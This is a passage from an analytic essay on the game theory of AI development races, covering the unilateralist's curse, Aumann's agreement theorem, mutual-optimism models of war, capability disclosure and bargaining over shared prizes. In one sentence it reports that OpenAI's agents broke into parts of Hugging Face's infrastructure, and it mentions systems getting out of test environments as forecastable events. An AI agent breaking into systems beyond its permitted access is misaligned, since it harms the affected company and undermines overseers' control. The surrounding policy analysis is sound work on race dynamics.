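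Assuming independent errors probably exaggerates the curse. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were one half, the chance that at least one of five builds would fall from 58 to about 41 percent. Selection could make the curse worse, because people who think AI is very dangerous may be less willing to run an AI company. If errors were independent but the developers' estimates centred on 15 percent instead of the true 20, the chance would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

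The curse affects agreements too. A pause that every developer must join needs the consent of the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse and give the UN Security Council as an example.

One remedy requires no communication between developers. Bidders in an auction know that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder offers less than its own estimate. A developer can likewise ask what the risk would be if its own estimate were the lowest of the five. In the example, a developer with no other information about the risk should add almost 12 percentage points. An estimate of 5 percent would become about 17 percent, and the developer would not start the race. The correction is less useful once another developer has started, because the decision is then whether to join.

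The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses how agents can also learn from what others do. If four capable rivals have chosen not to build, their restraint suggests that they think the risk is high. But the actual race offers little restraint to learn from. A rival's decision to build is only weak evidence that it thinks the risk is low, since it may be building out of fear.

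*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole argument on historical grounds. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their "principle of conformity", which discourages agents from acting alone. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but it has less force for AI, because people could recover from most past mistakes and nobody would survive the catastrophe in question to learn from it.

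Pooling the estimates would be a better remedy. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so it would fall below the threshold only about 1 percent of the time. So whether optimism can start a race depends heavily on whether developers would still rely on their own estimates if they knew each other's.

### Whether rational people can agree to disagree

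Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain conditions they would not. His theorem has three premises:

- **A common prior.** Before getting any private information, both people assign the same probabilities to everything.
- **Rational updating.** Each revises those probabilities correctly in light of what it learns.
- **Common knowledge of the results.** Both revised probabilities for the event in question are common knowledge.

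If all three hold, the two revised probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know contains the true one. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and she would assign the event the same probability in every piece, since otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. Her probability is therefore the event's probability in the whole set. The same is true for the second person, whose information divides the set differently. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability in that set, so their probabilities are equal.

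Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people start by thinking that every bias of the coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and the second puts it at one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their answer to one half.

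If neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, the same two numbers are less informative. Each may give more weight to their own tosses, and one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. The theorem implies that they will end up agreeing if they keep exchanging their revised numbers. Statements about AI risk resemble this second case, because someone who hears a figure of 10 percent cannot tell how much evidence it is based on.

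Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann's, there are four equally likely situations, and AI is dangerous in the first and the fourth. Developer A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Developer B can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first situation, A puts the probability of danger at one half and B puts it at one third. A can work out B's estimate because B would say one third in both situations A considers possible, and B can work out A's because A always says one half.

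They can keep disagreeing because B cannot rule out the third situation, in which A would not know whether B's number was one third or one. If A announced that it knew B's number, B could rule out the third situation and would change its number to one half. So arguing about the risk can be productive even after everyone has heard everyone else's figure.

### Why mutual optimism might not cause war

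Political scientists have debated whether the same reasoning rules out wars in which both sides expect to do well. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that it does, and introduces the idea with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then choose whether to play. If both agree, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins.

Alice might think she should play if she has a 4 or more. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is not good enough either. Even with a 6, each can expect only to tie and pay a fee, so neither ever plays.

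Fey and Ramsay's theorem about war assumes that the two sides share a prior, process their information rationally, and both know when a war is about to happen. It also assumes that war is costly and that either side can avoid it by choosing a settlement, whose terms do not depend on who chose it.

Suppose that war nevertheless broke out in some set of situations. Each side would then expect at least as much from fighting, after subtracting its cost of the war, as from the settlement. Both sides know when there is war and share a prior, so both can average over the same situations. On average, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. Together they would therefore expect 1 minus the total cost of the war from fighting and 1 from settling, so fighting cannot be at least as good as settling for both. Each side should have taken the other's willingness to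 fight as evidence that its own estimate was too optimistic.

In 2011, Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay's conclusion comes from the premise that either side can impose a settlement. Suppose war is worth a quarter of the prize to each side, and the settlement gives four fifths to one side and one fifth to the other. The side offered a fifth would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because its rival chooses the settlement. Neither side is uncertain about anything in this example, so the peace does not depend on their beliefs.

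Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model in which a defender makes an offer and a challenger accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that a strong challenger would win 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and that war costs each side 10 percent of the prize. A strong challenger will then accept no less than 65 percent of the prize, and a weak one no less than 15 percent. The defender does not know which type it faces. If it thinks the challenger is less than 71 percent likely to be strong, its best choice is to offer 15 percent, even though a strong challenger would reject that and fight. In their account, optimism causes war by leading the defender to risk war for better terms.

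Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that the optimism in this model isn't mutual because only one side has private information. They define mutual optimism in bargaining as a state in which the two sides' expectations leave no division of the prize that both would accept. In the example above, war can occur without mutual optimism in this sense. If the defender thinks the challenger is 65 percent likely to be strong, the defender expects 0.325 from war, and a strong challenger expects 0.65. These add up to less than 1, so some divisions would be acceptable to both, but the defender still makes the low offer and a strong challenger still fights.

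Fey and Ramsay also dropped the premise that both sides must agree to fight. They found that when either side can start a war, there is some chance of war as long as one side might be optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light may be on when both are in, but only one needs to be there to turn it on.

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) shows that two countries can fight even when both are pessimistic about war. Suppose two thirds of countries are strong and one third weak. A strong country beats a weak one 65 percent of the time, and all other wars are even. Each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, and peace gives each half. A strong country wins 55 percent of its wars on average, so it expects war to be worth 0.45 of the prize, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace. But if only strong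 rivals attack, war with them happens whatever it does, so its decision matters only when the rival is weak. War is then worth 0.55, so strong countries attack.

### Which premises hold for AI

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem assumes that both sides must agree to the contest, which is not true of AI. Any developer with enough money and chips can build advanced AI without its rivals' consent, and no developer can impose a halt on the others. Slantchev and Tarar's objection therefore applies, and the theorem gives no reason to think that rational developers would avoid the race. Fey and Ramsay's later result fits AI better because one optimistic developer is enough to start the race, as in the unilateralist's curse.

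AI also differs from war in what the parties are optimistic about. If two developers each expect to win, or each think themselves the safer one, they cannot both be right, and comparing their views would reveal the conflict. But both can put q at 2 percent without contradicting each other. If the true figure is 20 percent, they can share everything they know and still build, because Aumann's theorem guarantees that they will agree, not that their estimate will be accurate.

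Aumann's theorem requires two people's views to be common knowledge, and this condition is only partly met. Company heads come close to meeting it by giving their opinions in public, but Aumann adds that the two people must trust each other. Listeners have little reason to move towards an estimate that they think serves the speaker's interests. Huang may have an interest in sounding optimistic, since he sells chips to the companies that are racing. Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are self-interested too, because strict rules could favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

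The common prior is the weakest premise of Aumann's theorem. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, and thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other do in fact disagree. Different priors hardly matter when there is plenty of evidence, since people who start from them reach similar conclusions. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is very little evidence to bring people's views closer.

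If one developer starts out as if it had seen 1 disaster in 50 comparable projects, and another as if it had seen 10 in 50, they will estimate the risk at 2 and 20 percent. After five projects without a disaster, their estimates will be 1.8 and 18 percent, still on opposite sides of a 10 percent threshold. The more worried developer would need to see 50 safe projects to come down to the threshold, and a single catastrophe would end the chance to keep learning this way. Lesser incidents can also provide evidence, but the two developers may disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from a break-in by today's AI agents.

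Rational people can therefore keep disagreeing about the risk, provided that rationality allows them to have different priors. If it doesn't, lasting disagreement means that someone is making a mistake or concealing what they think. According to Econlib's summary of *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, merely knowing someone's opinion gives a powerful summary of everything that person knows. On that view, a developer that hears experts put the risk at 10 percent and keeps its own estimate at 1 percent should explain what it knows that they don't.

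### Overconfidence and motivated belief

Two other explanations treat the optimism as a mistake. An overconfident developer trusts its judgment or its safety methods more than its evidence warrants. A developer with a motivated belief thinks the risk is low, or its own project safe, partly because it wants to. Aumann mentions both possibilities, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on systematic errors of judgment and reporting Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information.

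Such errors matter more for AI than in Fey and Ramsay's first model. Fey and Ramsay proved that its leaders would not fight, even if they ignore bad news, as long as they share a prior and either side can choose a settlement. No AI developer can choose a settlement for the others, so a single developer that ignores bad news can start the race.

Motivated belief seems most likely to affect how developers compare themselves with their rivals. A developer's belief that it is the careful one is flattering, justifies continuing, and is hard for outsiders to check. If six developers each believe they are the safest, at least five are wrong. This doesn't prove that any particular one is fooling itself, since a company knows more about its own precautions than about its rivals'. But if developers shared a prior and judged correctly, the chance each gave itself of being safer than a given rival would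 average 50 percent across both companies over many such comparisons. If most gave themselves 80 percent, many would be overrating themselves.

Another test is how people respond to news. Rational optimists should revise their estimates in proportion to the evidence, whether good or bad. Overconfident people would revise too little in both directions, and people with motivated beliefs would accept good news more readily than bad. OpenAI's report that its agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, was bad news for everyone. Amodei cited it when he called for a slower pace, while Huang dismissed the worries. This contrast proves little, because they may have started from different priors, and neither is known to have given a probability before and after the incident.

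Motivated beliefs should also change when a person's interests change. If researchers' risk estimates rose soon after they left a company or sold their shares, with no new evidence about AI, that would suggest their earlier estimates were wishful. Coxon's estimate of 10 percent looks like an example, but Amodei has given a figure at least that high while running the same company. More worried people are also more likely to leave, so a useful study would have to follow the same people over time rather than compare those who stay with those who leave.

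Developers could test for overconfidence by recording forecasts about smaller events, such as the chance that a new system will get out of its test environment. If events they gave a 2 percent chance happened 10 percent of the time, they would have reason to distrust their estimates of the larger risk. A good record would be weaker evidence for trusting those estimates, because a developer can be right about how today's systems behave in tests and wrong about a superintelligence.

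## What rivals know about each other's capabilities

Developers can misjudge each other's progress as well as the risk. They are all uncertain about the risk, so pooling their evidence helps them all. But each developer already knows roughly how far it has got, and it can gain by misleading its rivals. It may hide a breakthrough so that they don't speed up, or exaggerate one so that they give up.

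Like Rotblat, Albert Einstein overestimated the German atomic bomb project. He had warned the US government that Germany might build a bomb, but later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). Better evidence about the bomb's dangers would not have corrected his overestimate. But accurate information about rivals doesn't always calm a race, because it can also reveal that the race is close.

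### A race between skill and caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

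A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it with a safety level just below s − Δ. The laggard would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

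s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

Let e be 0.5. A leader with a narrow lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The laggard's expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, more than the 0.3 it would get if the leader won. A leader with a wide lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more takes no risk.

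### How knowledge changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that chance gives each of n teams a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners. They compare three conditions:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** All teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.
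- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower, so weak teams take the most risk.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The leader chooses Δ/e, as above.

Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
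| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell that it is weak and needs to take risks to win, or that it is just behind a rival it could catch.

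If teams already know their own capabilities, learning each other's can raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins, and it takes a large risk only if it is weak. A dangerous outcome then requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When everyone's capability is public, a dangerous outcome requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which can happen even if both are strong. This is why disclosure raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent at an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

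The averages conceal how much depends on the gap. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, particular pairs of teams would face these risks:

| Leader's and laggard's capability | Each knows its own | Both known |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9 and 0.8** | 40% | 80% |
| **0.9 and 0.3** | 40% | 0% |
| **0.2 and 0.1** | 87% | 80% |

A strong leader abandons most of its precautions if it discovers that a rival is right behind it, but it can be completely safe if it learns the rival is far behind.

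The danger of disclosure therefore depends on enmity, which may be low, judging by the threshold model. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, enmity is only 0.2 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, because losing is much closer in value to winning than to catastrophe. At that level, disclosure lowers the average risk unless μ is above about 2.5. The finding that disclosure raises risk mostly applies to racers who consider defeat almost as bad as catastrophe. Enmity is 1 in Katzke and Futerman's example, in which the United States sees Chinese dominance as no better than extinction.

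When teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12 to 27 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 5 to 4 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

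### Why both sides want the gap to look wide

Armstrong and colleagues don't let teams lie in their model, but it shows who would gain from lying. With the narrow lead of 0.1 again and e at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and gets an average payoff of 0.2. The laggard chooses 0.1, which is just low enough for it to win if the leader chooses any level above 0.2.

Now suppose the leader convinces the laggard that its lead is 0.4. The laggard thinks it has little chance of winning, so it raises its safety level to 0.4. The leader can then raise its own safety level to almost 0.5 and still win, so its payoff rises from 0.2 to almost 0.5.

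The laggard has an even stronger reason to hide its progress than the leader has to exaggerate its own. If the laggard convinces the leader that the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The laggard can then win with a safety level of almost 0.7, which raises its payoff from 0.1 to almost 0.7.

Either lie would make this race safer if the other side believed it. But each side knows that the other has a reason to lie, so neither can rely on what it hears, even when it is true. Suppose the lead is 0.4, but the laggard thinks this is a bluff and acts as if the lead were 0.1. If the leader knows this, it has to cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.5 to stay ahead, and the risk rises from 20 to 50 percent. As in Fearon's argument about private information, the leader would like to reveal the truth but can't do so just by stating it, because a less capable leader would make the same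 claim.

A company may also exaggerate its progress to attract investors and staff, or keep it quiet to protect trade secrets. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) warns that AI companies might withhold information even from government safety institutes if no law requires them to share it. It adds that secrets leaked to rival states could help those states catch up faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy. If so, a race would also make it harder for rivals to judge each other's capabilities.

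States have similar reasons to hide or display what they can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof of concept can bring more competition, which is a reason to hide it. But they also note that a state may want to demonstrate its strength to deter rivals, and give the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples. A test is more convincing than a claim because it is harder for a state without the weapon to fake.

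### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with the slightest advantage in its score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, and a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level. State i beats state j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the precipice*.

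Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure is harmful. In the main worked example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if decisiveness, m, is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, two states that know they are close have less reason to cut corners for a small advantage, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less to the change, and the weaker ones keep taking risks.

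Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily and eventually went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry anyway.

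According to earlier work on mistaken beliefs, a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical case for the danger of overestimation is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union hoped the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

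This case supports the first effect better than the second. If states give up when they think they are far behind, the Air Force's estimate should have discouraged the Americans. Emery-Xu and colleagues answer that the Soviets never proved their claims, so the Americans did not treat the gap as public knowledge. The Americans' mistaken belief that they were behind also cannot explain most of the build-up, because the United States went from 40 missiles to over 1,000 in the four years after it discovered it was ahead.

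Two other cases concern rivals that were closer than they seemed. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, revealing a lead that the US government had underestimated. The United States responded by speeding up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990, without provoking a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and they differed in many ways besides what rivals knew.

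Together, the two models suggest that disclosure lowers the risk when the gap is wide, when rivals overestimate each other, or when luck matters a lot. It raises the risk when the race is close and decisive and the rivals are bitter enemies. But rivals have to decide whether to disclose before they know how wide the gap is.

### When a state that is behind deploys early

A state that knows it is behind can use a dangerous technology before it understands it, instead of giving up. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when it would do so. In its model, two states start at different levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's. In every round, each state either deploys the technology or waits. Waiting gives it some chance of reaching the next level, where the technology is equally powerful but safer. A state that reaches the top level can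 deploy without any danger and is sure to win, unless its rival gets there too.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows how enmity and capability together affect whether it deploys. In this version, the leader will win safely unless the laggard deploys now. Deploying gives the laggard a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader still wins. Winning is worth 0 to the laggard, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e again measures enmity. Deploying is therefore worth −0.1 − 0.7e and waiting is worth −e, so the laggard deploys if e is above one third. If its chance of winning were only 2 percent, it would deploy only if e were above about 0.83.

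A laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. If it is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits to deploy. Stafford and colleagues find that whether the laggard would wait determines whether a close race is safer than an unequal one. Catching up lowers the risk when the laggard is already hostile and capable, because it can achieve the same performance with a safer version, but raises the risk when the laggard was waiting, because it may then start deploying. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

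In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider known lead always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result because in their model the laggard can win by luck and a state that learns more can be safer without losing performance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied unsafe development in the laboratory.

Making the technology somewhat safer can backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, and both states deploy the most powerful version they can if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Above that, the laggard can be expected to hold back, provided the states settle on the safest course available to them. Cutting the risk from 18 to 16 percent could increase the overall chance of disaster by leading the laggard to deploy too. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who may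 deploy even at the higher risk.

### Models that rivals cannot yet see

AI companies use strong models internally before releasing them, so none of the three information conditions describes their race exactly. A company knows what its own internal models can do, but sees its rivals' models only after a delay. A release establishes only a minimum for what a rival can do. A company that seems to be two months ahead may be behind if its rival has a better model in-house.

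*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a version of this problem. Two firms develop at the pace of safety research, which is a fraction g of their maximum speed, and each sees the other's progress after a delay of L. If one of them secretly goes at full speed, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can notice. With safety research at half the maximum speed and a delay of six months, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then speed up too, but it can't close the gap while both go at full speed. A longer delay therefore makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive.

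Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an "embedded evaluator" from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the precipice* seems to imply the opposite for close and hostile rivals. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so each keeps to the slower pace for fear that the other will start racing. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once, and can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up.

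Embedded evaluators are therefore more clearly useful as part of a slowdown than without one. They could confirm that each company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing a ranking, so two close rivals would not learn from them how close they are. But if a company can exclude evaluators from its most important projects, the original problem remains.

AI may also have moved away from the conditions that make these races safest. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and developers are confident of rapid progress. Both conditions fit the leading companies better today than in 2013. But nobody has measured m for AI, and companies that are sure of steady progress could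 be wrong about the last steps to superintelligence.

### Choices missing from the models

Both *Racing to the precipice* and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model fix in advance what each rival knows. Rivals cannot choose to disclose, bluff or spy, though the incentives to do so are strong. Information also never improves a rival's technology in these models, whereas in reality, finding out how a rival did something can help a developer do it too. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Disclosing test results is safer in this respect than disclosing methods, but the two can be hard to separate.

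Both models also require every participant to race. A team can be very careful, but it can't stay out or agree to a joint halt. This restriction matters when the loser's project is dangerous as well as the winner's. In the threshold model, a second builder that added enough danger had a reason to stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing responsibility for safety makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When enmity is 1 and neither state knows any capabilities, each chooses only half as much safety if both states' precautions count equally as it does if only the winner's count. Giving states the option to stay out could change that result.

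The models also assume that everyone knows how much a given loss of speed will improve safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a preprint that this assumption is restrictive, and that a risk-averse state would invest less in safety if it were less sure of the effect. The assumption also excludes the disagreements about risk that divide real developers, which accurate news about a rival's progress would not settle.

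## Bargaining when everything is known

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* cannot make a deal. Suppose instead that two rivals can negotiate, and that they agree on the risk and know everything relevant about each other. Fearon has a simple model of what two states in this position could agree on before a war.

States A and B dispute a prize, such as territory, that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it otherwise. Fighting costs A the equivalent of a share c_A of the prize and costs B a share c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer a peaceful division if A's share is between

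p − c_A and p + c_B.

The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

Fearon assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither leader would rather gamble for the whole prize than take a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. He thinks few leaders have liked such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception.

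### A race in place of a war

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) models the losses from war in a way that suits an AI race better. In his model, fighting destroys a fraction of the prize no matter who wins. If we replace that fraction with q, the probability of catastrophe, a race is worth p(1 − q) of the prize to A and (1 − p)(1 − q) to B.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, p is 0.6 and q is 20 percent. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 to B. If they can develop AI together without the risk, they have the full 100 to divide, so both prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 68 to racing. The width of this range, 20, equals the expected loss from racing. At a risk of 5 percent, the range shrinks to 5, between 57 and 62.

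The weaker side gains from a deal too. Suppose B makes a final offer that gives A 48, or slightly more. B then keeps about 52, compared with 32 from racing. Powell shows that under complete information, a state in B's position prefers such a concession to fighting, however large the concession has to be.

The example assumes that an agreement removes all the risk and causes no other loss. If careful development still had an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, only 92 would be left to divide, and A's share could be between 48 and 60. The range would disappear if the remaining risk and the loss from delay together reduced the prize by 20.

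It also sets the value of a catastrophe at 0, the same as losing the race. If a catastrophe is instead worth −900 to each side, nine times as bad as the prize is good, a race at 20 percent risk is worth 48 − 180 = −132 to A and −148 to B. Each side would then prefer a safe agreement to a race, even if the agreement gave it no share of the prize. A failure to agree is therefore harder to explain between rivals who fear extinction than between companies that fear losing their investment.

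### How optimism narrows the range

If both people in Fearon's $100 example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, so no split could satisfy both. The same can happen in an AI race, depending on what the rivals believe about the risk. The table shows the smallest share each side would accept.

| Beliefs | A's minimum | B's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A has a 60% chance, B 40%; risk is 20%** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
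| **A has a 60% chance, B 40%; risk is 5%** | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| **Each gives itself a 60% chance; risk is 20%** | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| **Each gives itself a 60% chance; risk is 5%** | 57 | 57 | 114 |

A deal is possible when the total is below 100. Two sides that are too hopeful about winning can still agree if they think the risk is 20 percent, but not if they think it is only 5 percent. Optimism about control can therefore prevent a deal that the two sides could have reached if they had been too optimistic only about winning.

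In general, if A gives itself a chance p of winning and B gives itself a chance r, they can agree on a split only if

(p + r)(1 − q) < 1.

If each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, a deal requires a risk above about 17 percent. If each thinks its chance is 90 percent, the risk must be above 44 percent. One side's optimism about controlling AI can be enough to prevent a deal. If each expects to win 60 percent of the time, but A puts the risk at 5 percent and B at 20, the minimum shares they would accept add up to 105 percent. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought can make a deal possible even if neither side changes its mind about who would win.

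The result at 5 percent depends on treating catastrophe as no worse than defeat. If catastrophe is valued at −900, each side would accept as little as 12, so they could easily agree. Even if each side gave itself a 60 percent chance of winning, a deal would fail only if the risk were below about 1 percent. The two kinds of optimism together are therefore a bigger obstacle to a deal between companies that count only their own value than to one between governments that count their citizens' lives.

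Rivals who cannot agree on a split could still agree to compete at a slower, safe pace, with the winner keeping the whole prize. If the prize is worth 100, a rival that expects to win 60 percent of the time values this deal at 60, compared with 57 for racing at a 5 percent risk of disaster. Neither side has to accept the other's view of the odds. The deal could fail if a side thought the slower pace would hurt its chances. A side that expected its chance of winning to fall from 60 to 55 percent would refuse the deal if racing carried a 5 percent risk, but accept it if the risk were 20 percent.

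Whether rational rivals could hold such beliefs is a separate question. Fearon adds that even if rational states disagree about the probability of winning, they should know that only one probability can be true, and therefore that there must be some division both would prefer to fighting.

### What the racers could divide

A share of 48 or 52 has to be made up of something one party can give another, and the simplest option is money. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies would promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model from *Racing to the precipice*. The clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. This gives companies less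 reason to give up safety for speed.

In that model's close race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's payoff was 0.2 and the laggard's was 0.1. If each company thinks a donated prize is worth 60 percent as much as winning it, and both pledge to donate 87 percent of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken. Its payoff rises to 0.65 and the laggard's to 0.59. The leader gives away most of its winnings but gains overall, because the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to zero.

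Bova and colleagues find that companies have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous, just as the bargaining range widens with q. But a leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe would lose by joining.

They also call early pledges credible, because companies that later learn where they stand in the race would rarely prefer having no clause. This gives companies a reason to stay in the agreement during the race, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to pay afterwards. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

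A joint project would avoid a contest over who finishes first. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that could own a powerful AI system together but would have to agree on the policy it should follow. If they couldn't agree, each might prefer to build its own, and the resulting race would leave both with less time for safety. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* also suggests helping developers agree on a joint system, as one way to prevent conflict between the systems they would otherwise build separately. Sharing a project is harder than sharing its profits because the partners must also agree on what the AI is for.

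Sharing access is less demanding. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests rewarding states that follow safety standards with preferential access to some insights about AI capabilities and early access to the commercial benefits. Access to the newest chips could also depend on compliance.

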